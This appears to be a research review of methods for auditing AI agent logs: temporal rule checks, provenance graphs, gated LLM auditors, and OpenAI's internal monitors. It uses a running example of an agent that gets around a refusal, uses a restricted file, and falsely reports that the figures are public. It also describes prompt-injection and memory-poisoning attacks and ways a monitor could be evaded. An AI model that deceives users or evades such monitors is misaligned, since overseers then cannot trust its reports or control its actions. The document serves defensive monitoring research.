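*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a method in which a language model labels each step with simple facts, such as whether an action uses a certain tool. A program then tracks the rule by progression and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or undecided.

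It also returns a witness, a list of the steps that changed the remaining condition. For the invented log, the witness would be records 3 and 5. The witness cannot leave out the real reason for the verdict, as an LLM auditor's explanation might, because the program computed the verdict from those steps. But it does not explain why the model chose its labels, so those could still need testing.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the method on logs from three simulated environments. The logs came from several LLM agents, which sometimes broke the rules they were given. The last column of the table gives the range of accuracy across the six models used as labellers.

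| Environment | Agent's task | One of the rules | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPC-Trucks | Deliver 20 packages by truck | Deliver package 2 before package 1 | 77–79% |
| TextWorld | Cook a meal | After taking an item, examine it in the next step | 87–99% |
| ScienceWorld | Use a thermometer | After opening a door, go through it in the next step | 98–99% |

The same models also served as LLM judges, which read the whole log with the rules in English and reported every violation. Some judges got no examples, and others got one to three examples of obeying or breaking each rule. A third group got the examples and a correct list of the facts at every step.

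The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported findings that are right) with recall (the share of true findings that the method reports). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a judge with 90% precision and 60% recall would score 0.72. Across 40 runs, the program with model-written labels had the highest F1 in all three environments, and even small labelling models matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The paper plots these scores but gives no figures for the margins.

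Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they could recognise the individual events but had trouble working out whether the order broke a rule. A labeller avoids that difficulty because it answers a narrow question about one step and doesn't have to keep track of earlier ones. That is probably why small models were good enough. The accuracy of the smallest, Qwen 2.5 7B, was within about a percentage point of Gemini 2.5 Pro's in two environments, though in TextWorld it was 87%, compared with 99% for Gemini.

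A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers wrote random sequences of events, such as "a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether event B had occurred at any point after event A. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at larger distances they did little better than guessing. The best models handled distances of up to 1,000 steps, but they also did worse when the rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. Adding more rules or more facts per step had similar effects. Rewriting the rules in more precise English, or adding the logical formula, did not reliably help.

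The comparison in the first experiment somewhat favours the program. The correct answers came from the same program with perfect labels, so a judge that followed the English rule was marked wrong wherever the formula differed from it. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be able to follow longer sequences. Even so, a program applies a rule to the hundredth event as reliably as to the second and costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to have a model do this.

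### When a label is wrong

Alamdari and colleagues prove that if every label is correct, the program reports a violation only when no later event could undo it. The proof doesn't cover wrong labels, and the program cannot detect them.

If the labeller overlooks the refusal in record 3, the ban never starts and the program treats the second request as ordinary. If the labeller mistakes the plan in record 4 for a request, the program reports a violation before the agent has made the request. It would then falsely flag an agent that wrote the same note and gave up. If the agent falsely claimed that somebody had given it permission and the labeller labelled the claim as real permission, the ban would end.

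The program catches the violation in the invented log only if both the refusal and the second request are labeled correctly. If each label is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the program catches the violation 96% of the time. If each is right 78% of the time, that falls to 61%. False labels also accumulate over a long log, as mistaken high ratings do when a single one is enough to flag a run.

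Overall accuracy may hide these errors, because most facts are false at most steps. A company should therefore measure how often its labeller catches the few events that matter. The result in the trucks environment is harder to explain, because all six models got more than a fifth of the labels wrong, yet the method did better than the alternatives. Perhaps many of the errors involved facts that rarely changed a verdict.

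In the basic version of TRAC, one wrong label can leave a rule permanently violated. Alamdari and colleagues therefore add a version that restarts each rule after a verdict, which limits the damage and lets the program count repeated violations. But restarting the rule also cancels the ban. If the agent in the invented log had asked for the file a third time, the restarted program would not have flagged the request unless the site had refused again. A judge reading the rule in English would probably flag it, which would count as the judge's mistake in the experiment.

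### Rules on logs that nobody wrote for them

Kekatos and colleagues tried temporal rules on logs that other researchers had published. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. In one log, the agent searched a database, read an entry and confirmed the deletion before deleting the entry, so the program did not flag the deletion. In another, the program flagged the agent for exporting data without approval.

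| Logs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC: harmful chains of calls that look harmless one by one | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| AgentDojo: successful attacks through planted instructions | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo: harmless runs | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

A false-positive rate of 29.3% is far too high for most uses. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 420 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the false positives to the logs, which rarely record approvals. If a log has no field for approval, a rule against payments without approval flags every payment. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where harmless agents also have to pay people, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, the same verdicts a simple list of risky words would have given.

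The logs also lacked timestamps, so it was impossible to check rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". The researchers propose twelve fields that a log should contain before anyone relies on it to check such rules.

A fixed rule can also be wrong in the same way every time. Kekatos and colleagues' program originally looked for the letters "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it also matched the names of tools for Slack, a messaging service. This and a similar mistake lowered the share of successful attacks flagged to 61.6% until the researchers corrected them. The calculation itself was sound, since three separate programs flagged exactly the same 347 STAC chains. The error occurred when the program turned the log into facts, the same step at which a language model could introduce an error by assigning a bad label.

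The timing of the flags was more encouraging. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, though usually only one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call.

### Tracing the figures to their source

The rules separated harmful runs from harmless ones better when the log showed where a value, such as the account number in a payment, had come from. Provenance is the recorded origin of a piece of data or an action, together with the steps that led to it. An auditor can draw it as a graph where the nodes are records or pieces of data and the links show how one led to another.

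*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes nine kinds of link. The table applies five of them to the invented log.

| From | To | Link | How the auditor knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second request (record 5) | Restricted file (record 5) | Generate | The software logged the call and its result |
| Restricted file (record 5) | Figures in the table (record 6) | Derive | The numbers match |
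| Refusal (record 3) | Second request (record 5) | Trigger | An inference from the order and the agent's note |
| "Not for publication" (record 5) | "All figures are public" (record 7) | Contradict | Somebody compares the two statements |
| Page opened earlier (record 2) | "All figures are public" (record 7) | Support | Only if the agent cites the page |

To find the origin of the figures, the auditor starts from the finished table and follows the links backwards:

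table → figures entered in record 6 → file returned in record 5 → second request

The path ends at a file that the site had marked "not for publication", but in record 7 the agent told the user that every figure was public. The auditor can therefore show that the report is false without knowing the agent's motives. A program could do most of this if someone had specified which marks make a source non-public. Matching the numbers would be harder if the agent had rounded them or converted them to another unit.

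The check needs to establish which source a figure came from, as well as whether it has one. To catch fabricated answers, Elkoussy and Perez propose requiring every name, file path and number in the final answer to appear in the output of some tool. The table in the invented log would pass, because all its figures appeared in a tool's output. The rule would catch an agent that made up the figures, but not one that took them from a forbidden file.

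An attacker may also be able to forge a source. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check that accepted a value if it had appeared earlier in the log. One planted line defeated the check on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by accepting a value only from the specific lookup that should have produced it, which lost no detections and added no flags on harmless runs. A similar rule for the invented log would accept a figure as public only if the agent had fetched it from a page on an approved list, and would ignore the page's description of itself.

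Provenance methods differ in what they trace and when. Wang and colleagues review 71 works. Some match the claims in an answer to passages that might support them, but usually ignore how the agent obtained those passages. Others act while the agent runs. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from outside data so that a web page cannot easily change what the agent does, and Fides labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness and limits where it may go. NeuroTaint traces similar data flows after the run, and AgenTracer replays runs with changes to find the step that caused a failure. None of the benchmarks in the survey covers the whole chain from source to final action, and few of the works report any protection against edited logs. Much of the work on controlling data flows has not yet been peer reviewed.

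### Turning a trace into an audit rule

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for rules on such graphs. Its graph, Agent-BOM, has two layers. One holds things that exist before the run, such as the model, its tools and its long-term memory. The other holds what happens during the run, such as goals, decisions and actions. Each audit rule has four parts, and the table shows them applied to the invented log.

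| Part of the rule | Invented log |
|---|---|
| Entry point: where to start | The figures entered in record 6 |
| Backward trace: where it came from | The restricted file, the second request and the refusal |
| Forward trace: what it led to | The false report in record 7 |
| Condition: what makes it a violation | The user allowed public pages only, the source was not public, and the agent used its figures |

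The forward trace keeps the auditor from treating every suspicious item as a harm. If the agent had obtained the file and then discarded it, the backward trace would be the same, but the third part of the condition would not be met. The agent would still have broken the rule about refusals, so an auditor would need both rules.

The researchers wrote ten rules of this form for a list of agent risks published by OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. They tested the rules in OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model, on four attacks they had staged themselves. In one, an attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the command in its long-term memory, then retrieved and ran it in a later session. Agent-BOM linked the deletion to the earlier session, which an auditor reading only the later session's log could not have done.

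The other attacks used a weather tool that secretly copied and deleted files, a forged message that spread among three agents, and a malicious agent that persuaded another to send email without asking the user. The rules reconstructed the path of every attack. But the researchers chose the attacks to match the risks the rules covered and tested no harmless runs, so the results give neither a true-positive nor a false-positive rate.

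Many of the conditions also depend on judgement rather than fixed tests. The rule for a hijacked goal, for instance, requires "semantic deviation" from the user's original request, and a person or model has to judge whether the agent's goal has deviated. The four-part form shows where that judgement is needed but does not remove the need for it.

### Following a claim back to its evidence

*LEDGER* starts from the agent's claims and helps a person find the relevant evidence. It keeps the original records and groups them into units of work, such as a command with its output, and then into phases, such as inspecting data or checking a result. Links show which files a step used or produced, which test checked a change, and which findings support a claim. In the invented log, a reviewer could trace the claim that all figures are public back to the restricted file.

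The LEDGER paper demonstrates its method on two sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using GPT-5.5. In the first, the agent cleaned a set of hourly air-quality readings and reported the daily pattern of pollution. LEDGER's graph linked the report to its tables and plot, and linked those to the script that produced them. It also showed that the script's first run failed because a piece of software was missing, and how the agent fixed the problem.

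The second session better shows why an auditor might want such a graph. The agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its tests passed. It then looked at how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned one successful test run, so a reader could easily have assumed that this run had checked everything. The graph showed which test covered the main function and which covered the safeguard.

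Only the lowest layer of LEDGER, the original records, comes from fixed rules. A language model decides how to group the records and which links to draw, so a link labelled "supports" may be wrong in the same ways as an LLM auditor's explanation. Reviewers can open the records behind each link. This is the right safeguard, but two demonstrations can't show whether it would help reviewers catch more errors or work faster. LEDGER's creators suggest rebuilding the graph several times from the same session to see whether the links stay the same. This would be a useful test, but a model could make the same mistake every time.

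### What rules and graphs miss

A rule can catch only what its writer foresaw. Suppose the agent in the invented log had asked a second agent to fetch the file. The result would have been the same, but the rule about refusals would not have flagged anything, because the first agent would have made no further request itself. Someone could extend the rule to cover requests through other agents, but probably only after seeing or imagining the trick. Srikumar and Nguyen object to relying on restrictions because they work only against predicted failures, and this objection also applies to rule checks. An LLM auditor might recognise a new trick.

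The records also do not usually show what an agent intended. The agent's note in record 4 may be the best evidence of intent in the log, but it is only the agent's own account. A rule can detect that the agent asked again after a refusal, but a reviewer has to judge whether it meant to get around the refusal or took it for a technical fault.

Finally, a graph may show that data reached an agent even though the data did not affect what the agent did. Suppose the agent read the restricted file after reading a public page that contained the same figures. The log would show that it had both sources, but an auditor could not tell from matching the numbers which one it had copied, or whether it would have produced the same table without the file. To answer the second question, the auditor would have to run the task again without the file, preferably several times, since an agent may act differently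 on each attempt.

Wang and colleagues therefore advise that developers who need to know why an agent acted should pay for the ability to replay runs before paying for more detailed logs. More detailed logs would show more of what the agent read, but no log could show what it would have done in different circumstances.

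## Combining an LLM auditor with rules and provenance checks

Rule checks and LLM auditors have different weaknesses, so an operator may want to use both. There are several ways to combine them.

The rules can run first and select which records the auditor judges. In the invented seven-record log, a rule about repeated requests could send record 5 to the auditor, with the earlier records as context. The auditor would not have to judge record 2, a routine page visit.

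The rules can also run last, after the auditor has read the whole log and written its explanation. A program then checks that explanation, for example by tracing the figures in the table back to the restricted file. If the trace fails, the operator can drop the flag or pass it to a person. This removes false flags but can't recover a harmful run that the auditor cleared. Fixed checks also can't correct every error a model judge makes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) adds such checks around a judge and still lists three kinds of error that have no fixed remedy, including misranking failures by severity.

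Finally, the operator can apply both the rules and the auditor to every log, and flag a run if either flags it or only if both do.

### What each combination does to the error rates

Suppose a rule check flags 60% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, and an LLM auditor flags 80% and 10%. If their errors are independent, both will flag 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% of harmful runs and 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of harmless ones. At least one will flag 1 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 92% of harmful runs and 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9% of harmless ones. The last column of the table assumes that one run in 1,000 is harmful.

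| Flag a run if | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule check flags it | 60% | 1% | 5.7% |
| The auditor flags it | 80% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Both flag it | 48% | 0.1% | 32% |
| Either flags it | 92% | 10.9% | 0.8% |

Requiring both checks to flag a run gives reviewers much less to read but misses more than half of the harmful runs. Accepting a flag from either check misses only 8%, but reviewers must clear about 118 false flags for each correct one. The better choice depends on how much harm each error does. For a blocking audit, *ScopeJudge* counts a miss as the worse error, because the violation goes ahead, whereas a false flag only sends a legitimate action to a person. But if people receive too many false flags, they may start approving flagged actions without much thought.

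The rates for gating are calculated the same way as for requiring both checks to flag a run, because the auditor can flag only runs that the gate selects. The rule check in the table would be a poor gate, since it would limit detection to 60% of harmful runs even with a perfect auditor. A gate should be looser than a rule that flags runs on its own. If a gate selected 95% of harmful runs and 30% of harmless ones, adding the same auditor would catch 76% of harmful runs and flag 3% of harmless ones. The auditor would read fewer than a third of the runs.

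### Shared blind spots

These figures are wrong if the two checks tend to fail on the same runs. Suppose the rule check misses 40 of 100 harmful runs and the auditor misses 20.

| Overlap between the misses | Missed by both | Caught if either is enough | Caught if both must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| As expected by chance | 8 | 92 | 48 |
| Complete | 20 | 80 | 60 |

With complete overlap, adding the rule check to the auditor catches nothing new. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general formula:

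P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first missed)

In the table, the auditor's miss rate on the 40 runs that the rule check missed is 0%, 20% or 50%, although its overall miss rate is always 20%. So an operator who knows only the overall rates can't tell how much a second check will add.

Overlap in false flags also makes requiring both checks to flag a run much less useful. If the auditor flags every harmless run that the rule check flags, the combined false-positive rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the share of correct flags then falls from 32% to under 5%.

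Three experiments measured how much the misses of rules and LLM judges overlap. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran 174 text-matching rules and several LLM judges on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them harmful enough to block. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in correct logs of agents that handle simulated medical records, then checked the logs with a rule program and with a majority vote of six open models. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted 300 faults in scripted runs at a simulated customer-support desk.

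| Pair of checks | First misses | Second misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: rules and one judge | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Yang: two judges | 10.5% | 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Ghafouri: rules and six judges | 29% | 13% | 3.8% | 3% |
| Mohammadi: rules and one judge | 33.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 13.7% |

Ghafouri and Mohammadi each paired two checks. The individual checks had similar error rates, but Mohammadi's pair together missed more than four times as many faults. Ghafouri's pair did better because its two checks tended to miss different kinds of fault. The rule program caught none of the wrong medical codes, but the judges caught them all. The judges caught only 35% of misreported clinical values, while the program caught 70%. For each of the other error types, at least one check caught every case, so the only faults that both missed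 were misreported clinical values.

Mohammadi's rules did not cover the agent's prose, and the judge rarely checked the final reply against the record, so both missed most of the promises that Mohammadi had inserted into replies. When a flag from either was enough, they caught 259 faults, only two more than the judge caught alone. An operator with these checks would gain more from adding a rule about promises than from improving the existing rules.

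Yang's comparison favours pairing a judge with rules over adding a second judge. This fits other researchers' finding that LLM auditors make correlated errors. Under a stricter count, which does not treat referring an action to a person as stopping it, between 19 and 32 harmful actions got past each set of three judges. The rules caught 17 to 28 of these, and a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. Adding a cheaper kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two such models made many of the same errors as LLM judges, so using them as a first stage gained little.

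Yang's samples were too small to establish that the rules and judges fail independently, and Yang did not test actions adapted to evade them. Ghafouri could not measure how often the combination flags harmless runs, because every harmless run in the test had already passed the rule program.

*AgentTrust* (2026), which describes the system that Yang's rules come from, measured both misses and false flags. When a judge reviewed every action that the rules had not blocked, misses fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but false flags rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. A follow-up, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), let the judge escalate an action only when the judge was confident. On 630 actions, misses fell from 6.1% to 0.9% and false flags stayed at 2.1%. The developers wrote these actions, so the figures may overstate how well the system works.

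### A gate whose rules a model writes

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* tests a gate in front of a blocking auditor. Some of its rules check only the action the agent is about to take, such as a shell command that matches a certain pattern. Others also require a match in earlier records, such as when an agent reads sensitive data and then tries to send something out.

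When a rule fires, the auditor receives the task, the most recent records and a description of the rule. The software includes the agents' own text in full but shortens ordinary tool output. After one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones, the software flags the run, blocks the action and stops the agent.

A language model writes both the gate rules and the auditor's prompt. It starts with a generic prompt and a single rule, which selects any action that could change something or send information out. In each round, it sees how often each rule fired, along with examples of harmful runs that got through and harmless runs that the auditor flagged. It then proposes new rules and a new prompt together. The software accepts them only if they increase

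J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, C is the average number of tokens used to audit a run, and C₀ is the starting configuration's average. The researchers set λ to 0.1, so halving C from C₀ raises the score as much as a five-percentage-point increase in TPR. On 80 tuning runs, the starting configuration scored 0.475 − 0.050 − 0.1 = 0.325. After five rounds, the score was 0.950 − 0.075 − 0.1 × 15.7/34.3 = 0.829.

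J gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of missed harm. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, 999 false flags count the same as one missed harmful run. A company whose agents rarely cause harm would probably want to give false positives more weight, which would lead to different rules.

The final test used 149 runs from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of simulated office tasks. None of these runs had been used for tuning. The researchers replayed published logs from four older models, so the auditor did not stop any actions as they happened. They kept only runs where a program that inspected the result and a GPT-4.1 judge agreed on the label. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out unclear cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the auditor and also wrote the rules.

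| What the auditor examined | Unsafe runs flagged, of 81 | Safe runs flagged, of 68 | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 66 (81.5%) | 8 (11.8%) | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions selected by the untuned gate | 30 (37.0%) | 9 (13.2%) | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Actions selected by the tuned gate | 59 (72.8%) | 4 (5.9%) | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate saved 69% of the tokens but caught seven fewer unsafe runs than the full audit. The full audit caught ten runs that the gate missed, so the gate must have caught three that the full audit missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The gate therefore probably loses some detections, but the number is unclear from this test.

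In five of the ten runs, the gate never selected the action that had triggered the alert in the full audit. These actions were a software upgrade, a call from Python that was not on the gate's keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks. The log identified the clicks only by element number, so the gate could not determine what the agent had clicked. Missing a final report would also be a problem in the invented log, because a gate that skipped messages to the user would never send the false statement in record 7 to the auditor. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but gave milder verdicts or too few suspicious ones.

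The untuned gate selected about four-fifths of the actions, yet with it the auditor caught fewer than half as many unsafe runs as when it examined every action. The skipped actions alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. The paper does not say which prompt the full audit used, but if it was the tuned one, the prompt may account for much of the difference. Running the tuned prompt with the untuned gate would have separated the effect of the prompt from that of the gate.

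### What the 72.8% depends on

The gate reduced false flags from eight to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reduction is plausible, because the auditor had fewer than a third as many opportunities to make a mistake. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 80 would be correct even with the gate, compared with about one in 145 with the full audit.

False flags were much more common in an earlier trial on 74 validation runs, where the tuned gate flagged 8 of the 33 safe runs, or 24.2%. The researchers attribute this to harmless runs that repeatedly drew suspicious verdicts. The gap between 5.9% and 24.2% is probably too large to be chance alone, even though both samples came from the same benchmark. A company that planned its review staff around the 5.9% rate could receive four times as many false flags as it expected.

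Fourteen of the 59 detections came solely from the model provider's safety filter, not from the auditor's judgement. The filter refused 15 of the 347 audit requests made with the tuned gate, and the researchers counted any run with a refusal as flagged. A refusal was a good sign of harm in this test, since only one of the affected runs was safe. But it gives the reviewer no explanation, and the provider could change the filter at any time. In one case, the filter refused a request involving a task to take screenshots "silently", then allowed it once the researchers removed that word.

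The results also depend on the rule that turns verdicts into flags. The table shows the share of unsafe runs flagged, with the share of safe runs flagged in brackets.

| How verdicts count | Every action | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 81.5% (11.8%) | 72.8% (5.9%) |
| Refusals do not count | At least 64.2% (8.8%) | At least 55.6% (4.4%) |
| Three suspicious verdicts do not count | 61.7% (7.4%) | 63.0% (4.4%) |

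The figures without refusals are minimums, because the audit stopped at a refusal and might have found something later. If suspicious verdicts are not added together, the full audit catches 50 unsafe runs and the gated audit catches 51, so much of the full audit's lead came from having more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts. With the tuned gate, adding suspicious verdicts together produced eight correct flags and one false flag on the test runs, but two correct and five false flags on the validation runs.

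The researchers also simulated two multi-agent systems. With or without the gate, the auditor flagged 100% of attacks and 0% of harmless runs. The gate cut token use by 82% in one system and 86% in the other. Each rate comes from only ten runs, and an auditor that caught 75% of attacks would still catch all ten about one time in 18.

### Signed receipts and a three-part auditor

In *Verifiability-First Agents*, Gupta (2025) proposes an auditor that combines rules, statistics and a language model. At the start of a task, the operator writes down the agent's goals, its forbidden actions and the conditions for extra checks. A separate program then signs a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, the time and hashes of the input and the result.

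The auditor checks each run in three ways. Fixed rules look for forbidden calls, a classifier trained on labelled behaviour looks for subtler drift, and a language check compares the agent's explanations and actions with the stated goals. A weighted formula combines the results into one alignment score. If the score falls below a threshold, the system can ask the agent to justify its action, pause it or take away its tools.

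Unlike simple "either" and "both" rules, a weighted score can let normal results on some checks offset a broken rule on another. Suppose three equally weighted checks each return a value from 0 (violation) to 1 (normal), and an average below 0.5 triggers an alert. An agent that breaks a rule but looks normal to the other two checks scores (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, which doesn't trigger one. An operator can prevent this by letting certain broken rules trigger an alert on their own. The language check also needs the original text as well as the receipts, because the auditor can't read a text from its hash.

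Gupta tested the whole system on 150 runs by agents with small models. The system detected violations in 11.9 seconds on average and had a 9% false-positive rate, while a simple log monitor took 21.8 seconds and had a 12% rate. Removing the auditor added 9.8 seconds to the detection time, and removing the receipts added 13.4 seconds.

The results do not include the share of violations that the system detected, so a fast average detection time could hide many missed violations. Gupta tested removing the whole auditor but not its rules, classifier or language check separately, so the experiment can't show whether three methods work better than one. The paper also proposes a benchmark called OPERA but reports no results on it. Some of the numbers conflict. The text gives a 12.4% improvement in detection time over the log monitor, but the times in the table imply 45%, and the text puts false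 positives under 7%. The design is sensible, but these results are weak evidence that it works.

### When a combination is worth having

Lower cost is the best-supported argument for a gate, since the 69% saving is large and easy to verify. Repeatability is a smaller advantage. When Ghafouri repeated some of the judges' assessments, the verdict was the same 93.4% of the time. A gate makes the choice of which runs to audit repeatable, but the verdict still comes from the model. An operator who needs a fully repeatable result has to let some rules flag a run without the auditor.

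Rules can also catch violations that an LLM auditor misses even when it has more evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript of each run and the source code of the fixed checks. The model still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that a pipeline with those checks had caught. When it also had the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two more false alarms. This result comes from only one model, but it suggests that operators should run fixed checks as programs rather than just describe them to a model.

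Provenance checks can also show whether two verdicts rest on different evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) ran each of four small models on each of three records, making twelve monitors that checked proposed payments against one record each. A rule that required yes verdicts from monitors reading at least two different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes. Both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. These results are for payments, where independent records exist. For the invented log, an auditor and a rule that both read the site's label on the file would count as one source.

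The main objection to gating is that nobody sees the runs the gate leaves out. Auditing a random sample of them, the usual remedy, works badly when harm is rare. The looser gate described earlier selects 95% of harmful runs and 30% of harmless ones. If 100 of 100,000 runs are harmful, it leaves five of them among roughly 70,000 unselected runs. A random 1% sample of those would include a harmful run only about one time in 20. Planting known harms in copies of harmless logs, as Ghafouri did, finds gaps with much less effort, but it tests only the harms that somebody thought to plant.

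Rules also need updating to catch new kinds of failure. Yang's rules missed 6.1% of harmful actions in a collection whose failures the developers had used to add rules, but 52.9% in a collection covering cloud services and other areas the rules did not target. Having a model rewrite the rules, as in the gated audit, makes updates easier but still requires examples of harmful runs that the rules missed.

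When Yang added a set of cloud rules, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught no action that three judges had missed. A company that already has a good auditor should write new rules for what the auditor misses, because rules written for what the old rules missed may only catch what the auditor already catches.

A harder problem arises when both checks use the same faulty log, because its errors can mislead both. If the invented log had omitted the refusal in record 3, neither the rule about repeated requests nor the auditor would have had a basis for flagging the second request. Agents' own reports can mislead an auditor in the same way, as Arslan's supply-chain experiment showed. No formula for combining verdicts can fix this, so the operator needs a second record that the agent's software did not write, such as the website's access log or the traffic log of a separate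 network server. A program could compare the two records and report any request that appears in only one.

Even a correct verdict can go out of date. If the agent edits a script after the auditor approves it, the approval doesn't cover the version that runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues recommend tying each check to the version it examined. For a script, the software could store a hash with the approval and refuse to run any file whose hash differs.

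## Log audits in use at AI companies

OpenAI combines several of these methods to audit its own agents. In March 2026, it described an LLM auditor that reads its coding agents' runs after the fact. It released a blocking audit in April, and in October it described a four-layer system that also covers training and evaluations. Almost every published figure on these audits comes from OpenAI. News reports mostly repeat the company's posts, so their agreement does not independently confirm the figures.

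### Reading coding runs after the fact

The auditor in the March system was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read each run in full, including the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The behavior it caught included agents trying to upload files to the public internet. In five months, the system monitored tens of millions of runs and sent about 1,000 conversations to human reviewers, according to the Mexican news site Entrelíneas. None of those conversations reached the highest severity level.

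These totals limit how high the false alarm rate could have been. Even if the system had read only ten million runs and all 1,000 cases were harmless, reviewers would have received one false flag per 10,000 runs. That rate of 0.01% is well below the 0.08% that the auditor in the earlier base-rate example needed for half its flags to be right. A thousand cases in five months is about seven a day, which a small team could read carefully.

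The totals don't show how many cases the auditor missed, because an auditor that picked 1,000 runs at random would have produced the same totals. The auditor may have reported no top-severity cases because none occurred, or because it overlooked them or scored them too low. The totals also cover only coding, so they could not have revealed gaps in monitoring elsewhere. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors.

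### A blocking audit at the edge of the sandbox

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a blocking audit for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in a set folder and run local commands. Anything else, such as a network call, needs the user's approval. Auto-review gives that decision to a second agent, which considers what the user wanted, the company's security policy and the likely effect of the action. The second agent reviews only actions that would go outside the sandbox.

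The table shows an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted its user 720 times instead of three. The figures do not show whether the seven refusals were right or how many of the 713 approved actions the reviewer should have refused.

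Trębacz and colleagues also compared the reviewer's decisions with users' decisions on a sample of internal runs from March 2026, and reported an approval rate of 99.1%. If the users were right to approve all of these actions, the reviewer's false-positive rate was 0.9% per action. An agent that asked to leave the sandbox 50 times would then have a 36% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, assuming independent errors. Such a refusal does little harm, because the reviewer explains its reasons and the agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

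But the users were probably not always right. Trębacz and colleagues say that people approve commands without fully understanding them, and that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's users had set Codex to allow every command beginning with "python". A high approval rate therefore partly measures agreement with people like these. Because users are this permissive, Auto-review could also make mistakes and still be safer than what it replaces.

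Real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so the safety tests used mainly synthetic ones.

| Test | Harmful cases caught |
|---|---|
| Overeager agents: unintended data transfers, weakened security, irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Planted instructions: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
| Planted instructions, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | 90.2% |
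| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors | 96.1% |

The 99.3% leaves out two kinds of attack that the reviewer handled less well. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let these cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, mislabeled cases explain part of the weaker result. The MonitoringBench figure may also be too high, because a harmful run counts as caught if the reviewer would refuse any action in it, even a harmless one.

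In the invented seven-record log, Auto-review would probably examine both requests for the file, because the default sandbox has no network access. At record 5, it could see the user's restriction and the earlier refusal, which should be enough to block the second request. It would not examine record 6 or 7, because neither editing a local table nor reporting to the user crosses the sandbox boundary. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could get around Auto-review by acting inside the sandbox or by making a request that looks harmless.

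The March system did read those records, but only after the agent had acted. It ran GPT-5.4 Thinking at its highest reasoning effort, while Auto-review used the same model at low effort. A check that the agent must wait for has to be quick, which probably makes it less accurate. In OpenAI's tests of Auto-review, more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

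Auto-review was optional at first. By October, OpenAI required it for all internal Codex use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The requirement closes a gap, because Auto-review has nothing to review when a user has switched approvals off, according to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

### The four layers of the October system

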